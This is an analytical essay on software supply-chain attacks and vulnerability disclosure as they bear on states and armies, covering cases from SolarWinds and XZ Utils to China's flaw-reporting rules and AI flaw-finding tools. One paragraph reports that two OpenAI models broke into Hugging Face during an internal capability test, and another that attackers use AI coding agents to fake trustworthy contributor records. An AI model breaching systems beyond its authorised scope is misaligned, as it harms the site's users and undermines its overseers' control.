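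Reading Orion's source code would not have exposed the malicious code, because the source didn't contain it. A state laboratory could have found it with a reproducible build, which few commercial products had. A state can compel a supplier to provide one, along with the source and the exact build tools, so the SolarWinds attack is a good argument for that power. Ownership alone would have achieved less, since the company's own staff missed the change. If the US government had required every agency to use the same network monitor, one bad update could have reached them all.

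The satellite attack of 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, was much easier to notice. It knocked 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and thousands of them never worked again, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. It also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. CyberScoop reported that Ukrainian officials described a "huge loss in communications".

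The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite network that the American company Viasat had bought from Eutelsat of France. Eutelsat's Italian subsidiary, Skylogic, still ran parts of the network during the handover. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment in Turin, where Skylogic has its headquarters, and moved on to the servers that managed the modems.

Accounts conflict about what the attackers did next. Paulus describes a hijacked software update. But Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) said that the attackers had sent legitimate management commands that overwrote the modems' memory, and that the company had no evidence that anyone had misused its normal update process. Ruben Santamarta, an independent researcher, took one of the dead modems apart and concluded that the attackers had installed malware that erased it. In 2023 a Viasat executive, speaking alongside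 a US National Security Agency (NSA) official, said the attackers had reached a server that delivered updates and had used it to send such malware.

The 2023 account is probably better because investigators had another year to work on it. It may also be compatible with the earlier report if the attackers used the update server without altering Viasat's official software. The difference still matters to an army, because checking that an update comes from the manufacturer does not protect a modem that will erase itself on a command from the network's own control centre.

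Viasat said the attack did not affect the government customers it served directly on the same satellite. This is mild evidence that putting the whole network under one authority would have helped, though the attackers may not have tried to reach those customers. The journalist Valentino reported in Aerospace America that some experts suspected the attackers had chosen Viasat because the network was changing hands. One of them, Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University, still expected satellite companies to need contractors to keep costs down.

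Santamarta pointed to a more basic weakness, that a single point of entry led to the whole network. A state operator could have built a network with the same weakness. A state could also have required internal barriers by contract, without owning the network.

### An open project

XZ Utils, the compression tool, depended for years on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, who described it as an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he lost control of it. "Jia Tan" sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and many useful ones afterwards. In 2022 other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. The people complaining appear nowhere else on the internet, and the attacker probably invented them.

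By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first release. Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on servers using some widely used Linux systems without logging in.

Andres Freund, the outside engineer who noticed the extra processor load, traced it to remote logins on his test machines. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), compares two failed logins, which took 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. He found the cause on 28 March, 33 days after the release. Most Linux distributions that had adopted the new version had put it only in their test editions.

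A state could have made the takeover harder by paying someone to help Collin, because the attacker exploited his lack of help. This would have required money and attention, but not authority over the project. A ministry could also have built the tool from the project's public repository instead of using the package Jia Tan had prepared, because part of the backdoor existed only in that package. An attacker who expected this precaution would have tried to hide everything in the repository, where more people might have seen it.

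The open ecosystem helped with discovery because Freund didn't need anyone's permission to trace the problem from a slow login, through two other components, to the altered package. A good engineer inside a ministry with full access to the code could have done the same. A customer who noticed a half-second delay in a closed product would have had to persuade the supplier to investigate, which would have been hard with so small a delay.

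Variety among Linux systems also limited the danger. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS didn't connect their login program to XZ Utils, so the backdoor would not have worked there. Five days after the release, a developer apparently unaware of the attack proposed a change to another component that would have cut the connection on the remaining systems. An army that standardises on one approved Linux system loses the protection of variety, although it may still benefit from changes like the one this developer proposed.

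### Package registries and AI tools

A package registry is a public site from which programmers' tools download components automatically. The biggest are npm, for the language JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python, the usual language of AI work. Anyone can publish on them, including attackers. The number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025, according to a count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

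In December 2024 the official package for YOLO, the family of object detectors that much of Ukraine's visual AI uses, contained code that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, according to *CHASE* (2026). Attackers had added the code by exploiting a weakness in the automated process that published the package. They seem to have wanted money, but a state with the same access could have tried to sabotage the library's ability to recognise tanks.

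Since then, attackers have turned to campaigns that reach many packages:

- **GitHub automation, March 2025.** Attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a tool that projects use in their automated builds. Niloy (2026), in *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*, puts the number of affected repositories at over 23,000.
- **Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025.** This program stole passwords and access keys from developers and used them to spread itself. It compromised 796 npm packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads. If it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it was designed to destroy the user's files, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).
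- **ChainDrop, August 2026.** A variant of Shai-Hulud infected more than 1,300 npm packages, as TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports.
- **PolinRider, November 2026.** Attackers linked to North Korea planted malicious code in more than 7,600 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026).

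AI developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold keys to expensive cloud services and private models. From February to May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP compromised packages on PyPI, npm and other services, then tried to move from AI software into the victims' wider networks. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a September attack that used packages from MemTensor, an AI company, to steal developers' credentials.

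The attacker can also be an AI model. On 16 July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the site where much of the industry stores AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. In *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, Yadav (2026) argues that defence ministries should treat the security of open AI models as a priority. A break-in at such a site could expose many armies and contractors at once if they all download their models there.

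AI may also make it easier to imitate "Jia Tan". In Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026), Rick Anthony, who manages a security product at Amazon, says that attackers use AI coding agents to build believable records as contributors. Their packages do useful work until the attackers turn them to other purposes. A contributor's history would then give reviewers weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it did in 2024.

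*Batten Down Your Packages*, by Google security researchers Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), reports that attacks on open-source packages have become larger and more common, but that they are "noisy" and people often find them much sooner than break-ins at vendors. Vendor break-ins remain rare and usually serve espionage against a few chosen targets.

Attackers have entered through both public package registries and the servers that deliver a program's updates. In March 2026 a North Korean group tricked the maintainer of axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads, and published malicious versions from his account. The registry removed them within three hours, but organisations in at least 13 countries had already been hit. Attackers controlled the update servers for the text editor Notepad++ for much longer, from June to December 2025. Notepad++ is open source, but its public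 code did not protect people who downloaded the finished program from a compromised server.

Popularity probably explains much of the quick discovery. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages in a campaign that began in August 2023, three years before the report. Another package, on PyPI, stole cloud credentials from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, and was downloaded about 37,000 times in that period. Axios gets several times that many downloads in an hour. Raymond's "many eyes" are therefore a poor reason to trust obscure components, which military software may well contain.

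The registries are also centrally controlled, but by private companies and foundations. npm's operator can remove a package for every user at once. In July 2026 npm stopped running packages' installation scripts by default, which closes a route that many attackers had used. PyPI began to refuse new files for releases more than 14 days old, because attackers with stolen keys had been adding poisoned files to old versions. Those files could reach even users who deliberately stayed on a tested version, unless they kept their own copy or checked that the file was unchanged.

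A ministry that ran its own registry would have the same powers over what its programmers download. It could store a fixed copy of each approved package and delete a bad one everywhere. The registry would also be a valuable target, because anyone who took it over could reach every programme that relied on it.

### Software that a state requires

In 2017, companies operating in Ukraine had few choices of tax-filing software, and most used M.E.Doc. The Russian hacking group Sandworm broke into the company that made M.E.Doc and tampered with the program's updates. Investigators later found a backdoor in updates from as early as April. On 27 June the group used the backdoor to release NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but made data practically impossible to recover.

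NotPetya spread from computer to computer on its own, partly using attack tools stolen from American intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact* puts the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck were among the victims.

Ukraine's tax rules had helped to make one small supplier a route into much of the economy, though the state had not planted anything. The state could have set security conditions for that privileged position, such as inspections of the update servers and separate approval of each release. A state that makes people install a program takes on a responsibility that an ordinary buyer does not have, because those people cannot avoid the program by choosing a more careful supplier.

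In China, malware has entered through tax software. In 2020 the American security company Trustwave reported that a Chinese bank had required one of Trustwave's clients to install a program for paying local taxes. The program worked, but it also installed a hidden component, which Trustwave named GoldenSpy, that gave outsiders full control of the computer. Removing the tax program left GoldenSpy in place. After Trustwave published its findings, someone used the same channel to send a tool that deleted GoldenSpy and its traces.

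The Atlantic Council's *Breaking trust* counts GoldenSpy among China's attacks and says the victim was a technology company that served Western defence sectors. Trustwave established what GoldenSpy could do but not who ordered it. It could have been the bank, the software maker, a criminal inside either company or a state agency. The speed of the clean-up suggests that somebody with access to the update channel was following the news.

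The requirement weakened assurance for the foreign company, which might have refused a program from an unknown supplier, or run it on an isolated computer if it had known the risk. A compulsory channel gives the Chinese state a chance to inspect or monitor others, but any outsider who captures the channel gets the same chance. NotPetya is the clearest example of this danger, because Russia took over a channel that Ukraine's own rules had made important.

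### A standard with a hidden key

States can also influence software indirectly, by shaping a technical standard that many suppliers follow. For example, the NSA promoted Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. NIST included it in a standard in 2006.

The method uses a secret number s and two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator works as follows:

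1. It calculates sQ and releases most of one coordinate of the result as its "random" output.
2. It calculates sP and takes its next secret number from that.
3. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part of the output, recover sQ and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = sP, this gives the next secret number and, with it, all later output.

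Whoever chose P and Q could therefore have kept d as a master key. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007 but did not say that anyone had done it. In 2013, The New York Times reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had written the standard and deliberately weakened it. NIST dropped the method the following year.

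Dual_EC's mathematics allows for a master key, but we can only infer that the NSA has the key for the standard's own Q, because nobody has published that key, d. The inference is strong because the method was slow and had few technical advantages, and because the NSA could have chosen the points in a way that ruled out the suspicion.

The American company Juniper Networks used Dual_EC with its own Q in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. In December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Academic researchers led by Stephen Checkoway compared old versions of ScreenOS and found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Juniper had meant to disguise Dual_EC's output with another generator, but a programming mistake skipped that step. Whoever held the number matching the new Q could therefore decrypt private traffic passing through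 the firewalls.

The replacement of Q and its effect are well established, but who replaced it is less certain. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation, attributed the change to hackers linked to the Chinese government. It also reported that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC because the Pentagon, an important customer, wanted it. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence for either claim.

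If the American inferences are right, a state used its influence over a standard to give itself secret access, and another attacker then replaced that access with its own. The attacker had to change only one constant because the rest of the mechanism was already in the product. American agencies also used Juniper's firewalls, so the state's influence had extended the damage to its own agencies.

Juniper took about three years to find the change in its closed code. Within days of Juniper's announcement, outsiders explained what the change did, which suggests that more people should have been able to inspect the code earlier. But public code alone would not have been enough, because suppliers kept using Dual_EC even after Shumow and Ferguson published their warning about it eight years before the announcement.

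### An outage without an attacker

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file meant to help its software recognise new attacks. The file contained one more item of data than the software was built to handle. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer. The company withdrew the file after about 80 minutes, by which time roughly 8.5 million devices had crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

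The usual checks for tampering would not have caught the file, because it came from CrowdStrike through the correct channel and nobody had altered it. A state certificate for CrowdStrike's program would probably not have covered a data file that changed several times a day. A rule requiring suppliers to send every update to a small group of machines first would have limited the damage, and either a state or a large customer could impose one.

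Many commentators drew the broader lesson that if most computers run the same software, one fault or attack can disable most of them together. Such uniformity is called monoculture, after the farming term for planting a single crop. The security expert Dan Geer and several colleagues had made this argument against Microsoft's dominance in 2003.

Using two security products instead of one makes an army less likely to lose all its machines, but more likely to lose some. Suppose each product has a 1% chance per year of disabling every machine that runs it. An army with one product has a 1% chance of losing all its machines. If it splits them equally between two unrelated products, the chance of losing them all in the same year falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least half rises to almost 2%. The expected number of lost machines stays the same. The split is clearly worthwhile for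 an army that can keep fighting with half its machines but not with none.

Each additional supplier can make espionage easier, because a spy who wants one copy of a war plan may need to get into only one of the products that protect it. An army that uses two products must also test both with the staff it had for one. Using several suppliers therefore protects better against outages and sabotage than against theft, and a ministry could reasonably want several for its drones but only one, very thoroughly examined, for its secret archive.

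News reports at the time noted that Chinese airlines and banks had largely kept running, because few organisations in China used CrowdStrike. Xinchuang's supporters could fairly count this as a benefit of replacing foreign software, but it came from using different software from the rest of the world. If a faulty update reached Kylin's 16 million installations at once, China would have a similar outage.

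### What a waiting period would have stopped

Central control lets a ministry make every unit wait before installing an update. The 60-day wait in the earlier example would have stopped only some of these failures.

| Case | Time from release to discovery | Would a 60-day wait have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike file | About 80 minutes | Yes |
| Axios | Under three hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | Yes |
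| M.E.Doc | About ten weeks from the first tampered update | No |
| SolarWinds | About eight months | No |
| Juniper | About three years | No |
| Oldest of the eight npm packages | About three years | No |

Waiting works best against attacks and mistakes that cause obvious trouble. It is much weaker against patient espionage, which an army may fear more. The table also omits attacks that nobody has found, which would all belong at the bottom.

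A far shorter wait would stop many registry attacks. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours for new npm packages, and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, now waits three days by default. Either period would have kept out the poisoned axios versions, but not the XZ backdoor.

A long wait would also have defeated the purpose of the CrowdStrike file, since information about new attacks soon goes out of date. Installing such files on a few machines first is a better compromise. No waiting period could have helped Viasat's customers, because their modems carried out commands from the network without the customers' approval.

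### What the counts measure

*Breaking Trust*, by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is the best-known attempt to classify such attacks. Its 2020 edition covers 115 incidents over ten years and attributes 27 attacks to states, including eleven to China and five to Russia. States tended to hijack software updates, as in eight of the eleven Chinese cases. Attacks on open-source code usually came from criminals and were usually discovered quickly.

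The *Breaking Trust* update (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) found that 25% of the attacks in its collection hit software updates and 24% hit app stores and developer tools. States were responsible for at least 32 attacks. By 2023 the collection had grown to 168 attacks and 82 disclosures of flaws that attackers could have used (Atlantic Council, *Software Supply Chain Security*, 2023).

Sonatype, which tracks open-source packages, reports much larger numbers. *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023) gives Sonatype's counts as 216 attacks from February 2015 to June 2019, 929 in the following year, over 12,000 in the year after that and 88,000 in the 2022 report. Niloy cites more than 1.2 million malicious packages by 2026. A campaign with a thousand poisoned packages might be one incident in the Atlantic Council's data but would add a thousand to a count of packages.

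*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) gathered 174 malicious packages so that researchers could study how they worked. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) listed 107 ways to attack an open-source project and linked them to 94 real incidents. Niloy's newer collection has 999 incidents in five categories, each holding 18.5% to 22.4% of the total. This even spread is useful for training a program to tell the categories apart, but it does not show how often each kind of attack happens.

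These numbers cannot show whether open or state-controlled software suffers more attacks. Four of the five collections cover only open-source software. The Atlantic Council's collection also covers closed products, but its researchers relied on public reports, mostly about countries that Western security companies study. They describe their total as a lower limit and make no claim about how frequent attacks are.

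An attack enters such a collection only if someone finds it and someone publishes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open ecosystem and a closed state system each suffer 100 attacks. In the open one, people find 90 and publish all of them. In the closed one, examiners find 40 and the state allows 2 of those to become public. The published record would then contain 90 attacks on the open ecosystem and 2 on the closed system, even though examiners missed 60 attacks in the closed system and people missed only 10 in the open one.

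Open projects disclose backdoors publicly as part of fixing them. Freund had to warn the public about the one in XZ Utils because nobody had a list of everyone who used the software. A ministry can warn its own units privately and has good reasons to do so, such as keeping the attacker from learning of the discovery. The absence of a published backdoor in Kylin or Astra Linux is therefore very weak evidence that either system is free of them.

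Democracies also under-report attacks. Nineteen US agencies did not report SolarWinds as a "major incident", and 16 of them gave no further explanation, according to SC Media. Some attacks on closed states do become public, often because the attackers used a product that foreigners also use. In early 2026, for example, attackers altered the installer of DAEMON Tools, a program for handling disk images, in a campaign that targeted Russia among other countries. They then broke into government and scientific bodies in Belarus. Google's researchers could describe the campaign because the program is also used outside those two countries.

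The claim that people find attacks on open-source software sooner has a similar weakness, since nobody can measure how long an undiscovered attack has lasted. It is still more useful than the totals, because it fits the known individual cases and the number of users could plausibly explain it.

A ministry could get better evidence by testing its own defences. A trusted team could plant harmless changes in copies of its software, in the source, during the build and in an update, without telling the examiners where. If the examiners found 12 of 20, the ministry would have a rough detection rate and a list of eight places to improve. Running the same exercise on open-source and state-made components would let the ministry compare the two, which published attacks do not.

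## Who learns of a flaw and whether it is fixed

An examiner who finds a flaw has to tell someone who can repair it. Until the repair is running on the drone, anyone who knows about the flaw could use it to attack. It therefore matters who is told first, and under Chinese law the government is among the first.

### Forty-eight hours

Three Chinese authorities issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, reprint them in translation. Suppose a Chinese company builds the drone from the opening example and discovers that a specially made image can crash OpenCV, its image-processing library. If the rules cover the drone, they work like this:

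1. The company checks the flaw, assesses the possible harm and immediately tells the OpenCV project, because the fault lies upstream.
2. Within two days, the company reports the flaw to a platform of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The report gives the product, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the damage it could do.
3. The platform passes the report to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to CNCERT/CC, the national team for computer emergencies.
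4. The company organises a repair and helps its customers install it. Organisations that run affected networks must also repair them promptly.

OpenCV's programmers might need several weeks to fix a flaw that affects drones all over the world. The Chinese government would have a technical description of the flaw from the second day.

The rules also restrict publication. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix, unless they consult the supplier and the two ministries agree to early publication. They may not exaggerate the danger or release attack tools. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything. They may tell a foreign supplier about a flaw in its own product, but not other foreigners until the flaw is public.

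Much of this resembles ordinary good practice. Google's researchers, for example, normally give a supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Unusually, the state must also receive a report of the flaw while it is still unfixed.

It is unclear whether a drone counts as a "network product", or how the rules apply to multinational companies. Scott and colleagues suspect that some of the vagueness is deliberate, because it lets officials choose when to enforce the rules. The two-day deadline remains in force, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). According to TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026), a first group of 18 sites that collect flaws from researchers signed a code of conduct in November 2026. The code, organised by the MIIT platform, covers how the sites assess, handle and publish the flaws they receive.

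### From the ministry to the intelligence service

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) uses regulations and membership lists to trace where a report can go next. CNCERT/CC runs a second database, the CNVD, and shares its contents with partners that are meant to build the information into security products. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service; Beijing Topsec, an army contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a university centre in Shanghai that researches both attack and defence.

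The report about OpenCV could therefore pass from the drone maker to the MIIT, then to CNCERT/CC, then to an intelligence officer before anyone had fixed OpenCV. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with ties to hacking would be "negligent" not to use such access, which is a sensible inference from those organisations' incentives. But the lists only show who can receive reports, and don't show whether anyone has used one in an attack.

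The MSS also runs its own database, the CNNVD, to which private companies submit flaws. It had 15 partner companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. A top-tier partner must submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical, and employ at least 20 people to look for flaws. Lower tiers have smaller quotas. Cary and Del Rosso added up the quotas and found that the 151 companies together must employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

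The membership rules require these totals, but the ministry may receive more, or less if companies miss their quotas. The totals come from a partnership that companies apply to join, not from the 48-hour rule. But the two systems overlap. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified as members of the MIIT's databases, 48 also supply the MSS.

A Chinese ministry buying software has most reason to worry about CNITSEC, one of the two centres that issue Xinchuang's lists of approved products. CNITSEC also publishes the handbook for the CNNVD's partner companies, and Cary and Del Rosso cite research that attributes the centre to the MSS. If this is right, the organisation that vouches for an operating system belongs to a ministry that can gain from leaving flaws in that system unfixed. Cary and Del Rosso report no case in which the centre approved a product while hiding a flaw in it,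 but a buyer would have no way of finding out if it did.

### Signs that the state holds flaws back

In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the MSS had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. The 48-hour rule came four years later and sent more flaws into a system where this was probably already happening.

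Evidence about the rule itself is more limited. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more "zero-days", flaws that have no fix yet, and called the rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

They also found that the CNVD published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in 2022, down from a few hundred a year between 2018 and 2020. These systems are the computers that run factories and power stations. If the MIIT had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared later, once repairs were ready. At least one foreign manufacturer that obeyed the rule said it got no reports in return, while the number of flaws it heard about from China fell. Industrial equipment is slow to repair, so some of the missing flaws may have been waiting for a fix. But a manufacturer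 can't fix a flaw the ministry doesn't report to it unless it learns of the flaw another way.

### One flaw in both armies

A state that keeps a software flaw secret for use in attacks can leave its own forces exposed, because they mostly run the same software as their adversaries. If China's Ministry of State Security keeps a flaw in the Linux kernel secret to break into an American server, the same flaw may stay open in China's Kylin systems, which share that kernel.

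The ministry could repair Kylin without announcing the flaw, but anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed, and foreigners will obtain a program that has millions of copies. Secretly repairing only a few military networks would be safer, but it would leave Chinese banks and government offices exposed.

The United States is known to have made this mistake. NotPetya spread partly through stolen American tools that exploited a Windows flaw American intelligence had kept secret. Microsoft had released a fix three months before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed it, and American companies were among the victims.

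The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon somebody else finds it. Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance of finding it each month. The probability that the adversary has not found it after a year is 0.99^12, or about 89%. If better tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, that probability falls to 0.9^12, or about 28%. In the other 72% of cases, the state's own systems have been open to the adversary for part of the year.

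### Warning domestic users first

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that a state that learns of flaws early can protect its own people sooner. Cary and Del Rosso, who are otherwise critical of the system, take this argument seriously. A security company that receives a report can write a detection rule to give its customers some protection before the flaw is fixed. Such a rule might block any image file with the defect that crashes OpenCV. American security companies usually learn about a flaw only when it gets a public number or when they catch someone using it against a customer.

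Cary and Del Rosso write that the Chinese system has significant defensive advantages over the American one if Chinese security companies can see all the reports, but they could not confirm that the companies have this access. One of the MIIT's databases covers Xinchuang products used by the government, so the ministry has at least the beginnings of a central list of flaws in government software. The team that runs another database helps mobile app makers fix flaws.

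Even so, Cary and Del Rosso advise the US government against copying the system. The government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks. Companies already repaired reported flaws in an average of only nine days in 2018 and 2019. A central collection of flaws would also attract foreign spies. Cary and Del Rosso prefer giving flaws public identification numbers faster, so that every security company learns about them sooner.

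An army can make better use of early notice than the US government as a whole, because it controls its own networks. It could disconnect the affected drones or stop loading images from outside sources. However, each additional recipient of the report could leak it. If 25 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the repair is ready, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%.

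### The American procedure

American companies and researchers who find a flaw can report it to the supplier, and they generally don't have to tell the government. Nearly 300 organisations, many of them software companies, can give a flaw its public number.

The government has a separate procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for flaws that its own agencies find. Officials review the most severe flaws case by case and decide whether to keep each one secret for use in attacks or tell the supplier. Washington published the procedure's charter in 2017, and Australia, Britain and Canada have published parts of theirs. Scott and colleagues, citing a 2022 Pentagon memorandum, note that some agencies must use the procedure even for flaws in open-source code. A Pentagon programmer who found the OpenCV flaw might therefore have to submit it for review.

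The American government thus has the same conflict of interest as the Chinese one, but over a smaller share of the flaws. It decides what to do with the flaws its own agencies find, whereas the Chinese government also learns of those its companies find. Public documents don't make clear what the American government does with flaws that companies mention to it in information-sharing groups. The RMSV contains no procedure for deciding when the state may keep a flaw secret, and no acknowledgment that it might. The published American procedure is better than none, but an ally can't learn from it how many flaws in shared software the United States is keeping secret.

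### Alibaba and Log4j

The best-known dispute over early notice concerns Log4j, a small open-source library that programs use to record their activity. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security researcher at Alibaba's cloud business, emailed Log4j's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw. By 9 December he had warned them that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. By one estimate, a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable.

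Chen had followed accepted practice for researchers. Later that December, the MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Many reports describe the suspension as a punishment under the RMSV. Scott and colleagues are less sure, because an anonymous source told them the ministry had more likely used a clause in the partnership contract.

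If the flaw had been reported within two days, the ministry would have known about it by 26 November, 13 days before Chen's second warning. In that time officials could have told Chinese companies how to block the attack. They could also have given the MSS an easy way into a large part of the world's computers. They would have used the same information for both, and nobody outside the government could have told which they did first.

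### Did Chinese researchers stop reporting?

Scott and colleagues examined whether the rules would scare Chinese researchers out of reporting flaws. Software companies often credit the person or organisation that reported a flaw when they publish it. The team collected these credits from five suppliers and identified each credited organisation's country. They looked for changes after China published a draft law in July 2020 that included a reporting duty, after it published the RMSV in July 2021, and after the RMSV took effect that September.

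| Supplier | Records | Credits to Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14,740 | No significant change at any of the dates |
| Microsoft | 4,355 | Fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July 2020 |
| Red Hat | 3,307 | Fell in April 2017, long before the rules |
| VMware | 1,363 | No significant change at any of the dates |
| F5 | 335 | None in any period |

Only Microsoft's data fitted the theory. The team used a statistical program from Google to estimate how many Chinese credits there would have been without a change, based on earlier Chinese credits and on credits to everyone else. The estimate was about 27 a month after July 2020. The actual average was about 11, or 61% lower (95% interval 37% to 86%). The team used one predictor, although the program's developers recommend at least five, and calls the estimate "moderately convincing".

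However, US trade restrictions probably caused the drop. Of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020, 691 belonged to one company, Qihoo 360, which had only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. Microsoft also changed its rewards for reporting flaws that summer, but the later change came after the drop, and other companies kept reporting the kinds of flaw that Qihoo 360 had specialised in.

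The lost credits may not even mean that fewer flaws were reported. Credits to individuals and to companies of unknown nationality, along with flaws with no credit, rose by a similar amount for several months, so Microsoft may have kept publishing flaws reported by Qihoo 360 without naming it.

The Microsoft data cover 20 months after June 2020, so they include only about half a year with the RMSV in force, which is too short to rule out a slower effect. Some later figures suggest that publication at least continues. The Chinese security company QiAnXin counted 218 published flaws in Chinese-made software in the first half of 2025 and described the number as rising (*2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告*, 2025). This count does not show how long the ministries had known about the flaws.

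A trade restriction meant to protect American security may have deprived Microsoft of its most productive Chinese source of flaw reports. An army that uses software such as Windows can lose outside examiners through its own government's decisions as well as a rival's.

### AI tools on both sides

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It found that the practical gain in finding flaws was less certain.

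Glasswing resembles the Chinese system in that one central body decided which defenders got a head start. In Glasswing, that body was a company, and it gave them a tool instead of a list of flaws.

The head start may have lasted less than three months. In June, Qihoo 360's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said that the company's flaw-finding tool, Tulongfeng, was now comparable to Mythos. Lepore's *China develops extremely 'powerful weapon' that has flipped the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands". Security researchers also pointed to a new model from Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese systems have caught up with Mythos in some security tasks.

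360 claims that Tulongfeng has found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese government has confirmed 105, or about 3%. The total exceeds the minimum number of flaws that the MSS's 151 partner companies must together supply each year. The unconfirmed reports may be false alarms, duplicates, or real flaws that nobody has had time to check. In each case, someone has to read thousands of reports before the useful ones can lead to repairs.

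Years earlier, Zhou's company had been Microsoft's biggest Chinese source of flaw reports. The RMSV still allows the company to tell a foreign supplier about flaws in its own products. But according to Cary and Del Rosso, the company's chief executive said in 2017 that flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP tested how quickly the world could repair shared software. PHP is an open-source programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, including Wikipedia. Armies also use it, at least in web pages for managing equipment. According to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), both flaws could let an attacker run commands on some servers without logging in, and security researchers called the pair PHP2Shell.

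The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, found that someone had first noticed an underlying memory problem in 2024. Difficult technical trade-offs and a shortage of specialists had delayed the repair. In August 2026 Calif, a Californian security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two critical flaws. Another company, Wiz, separately found and reported both, according to EconoTimes' *Bitsight Finds China Patched Fewer PHP Hosts Than the U.S* (2026).

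The developers then had to prepare a repair in secret, but word of the flaw leaked. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the repairs came out four days later and that mass attacks began shortly afterwards. The early attacker may have learned of the flaw from the leak or found it independently.

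Governments in Europe and elsewhere took websites offline as a precaution. *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the disruption reached banks, airlines, railways and tax offices from Tokyo to Helsinki, and that the cloud company Cloudflare counted millions of hacking attempts. Most attempts seem to have failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports successful attacks late in the month, but not on a large scale.

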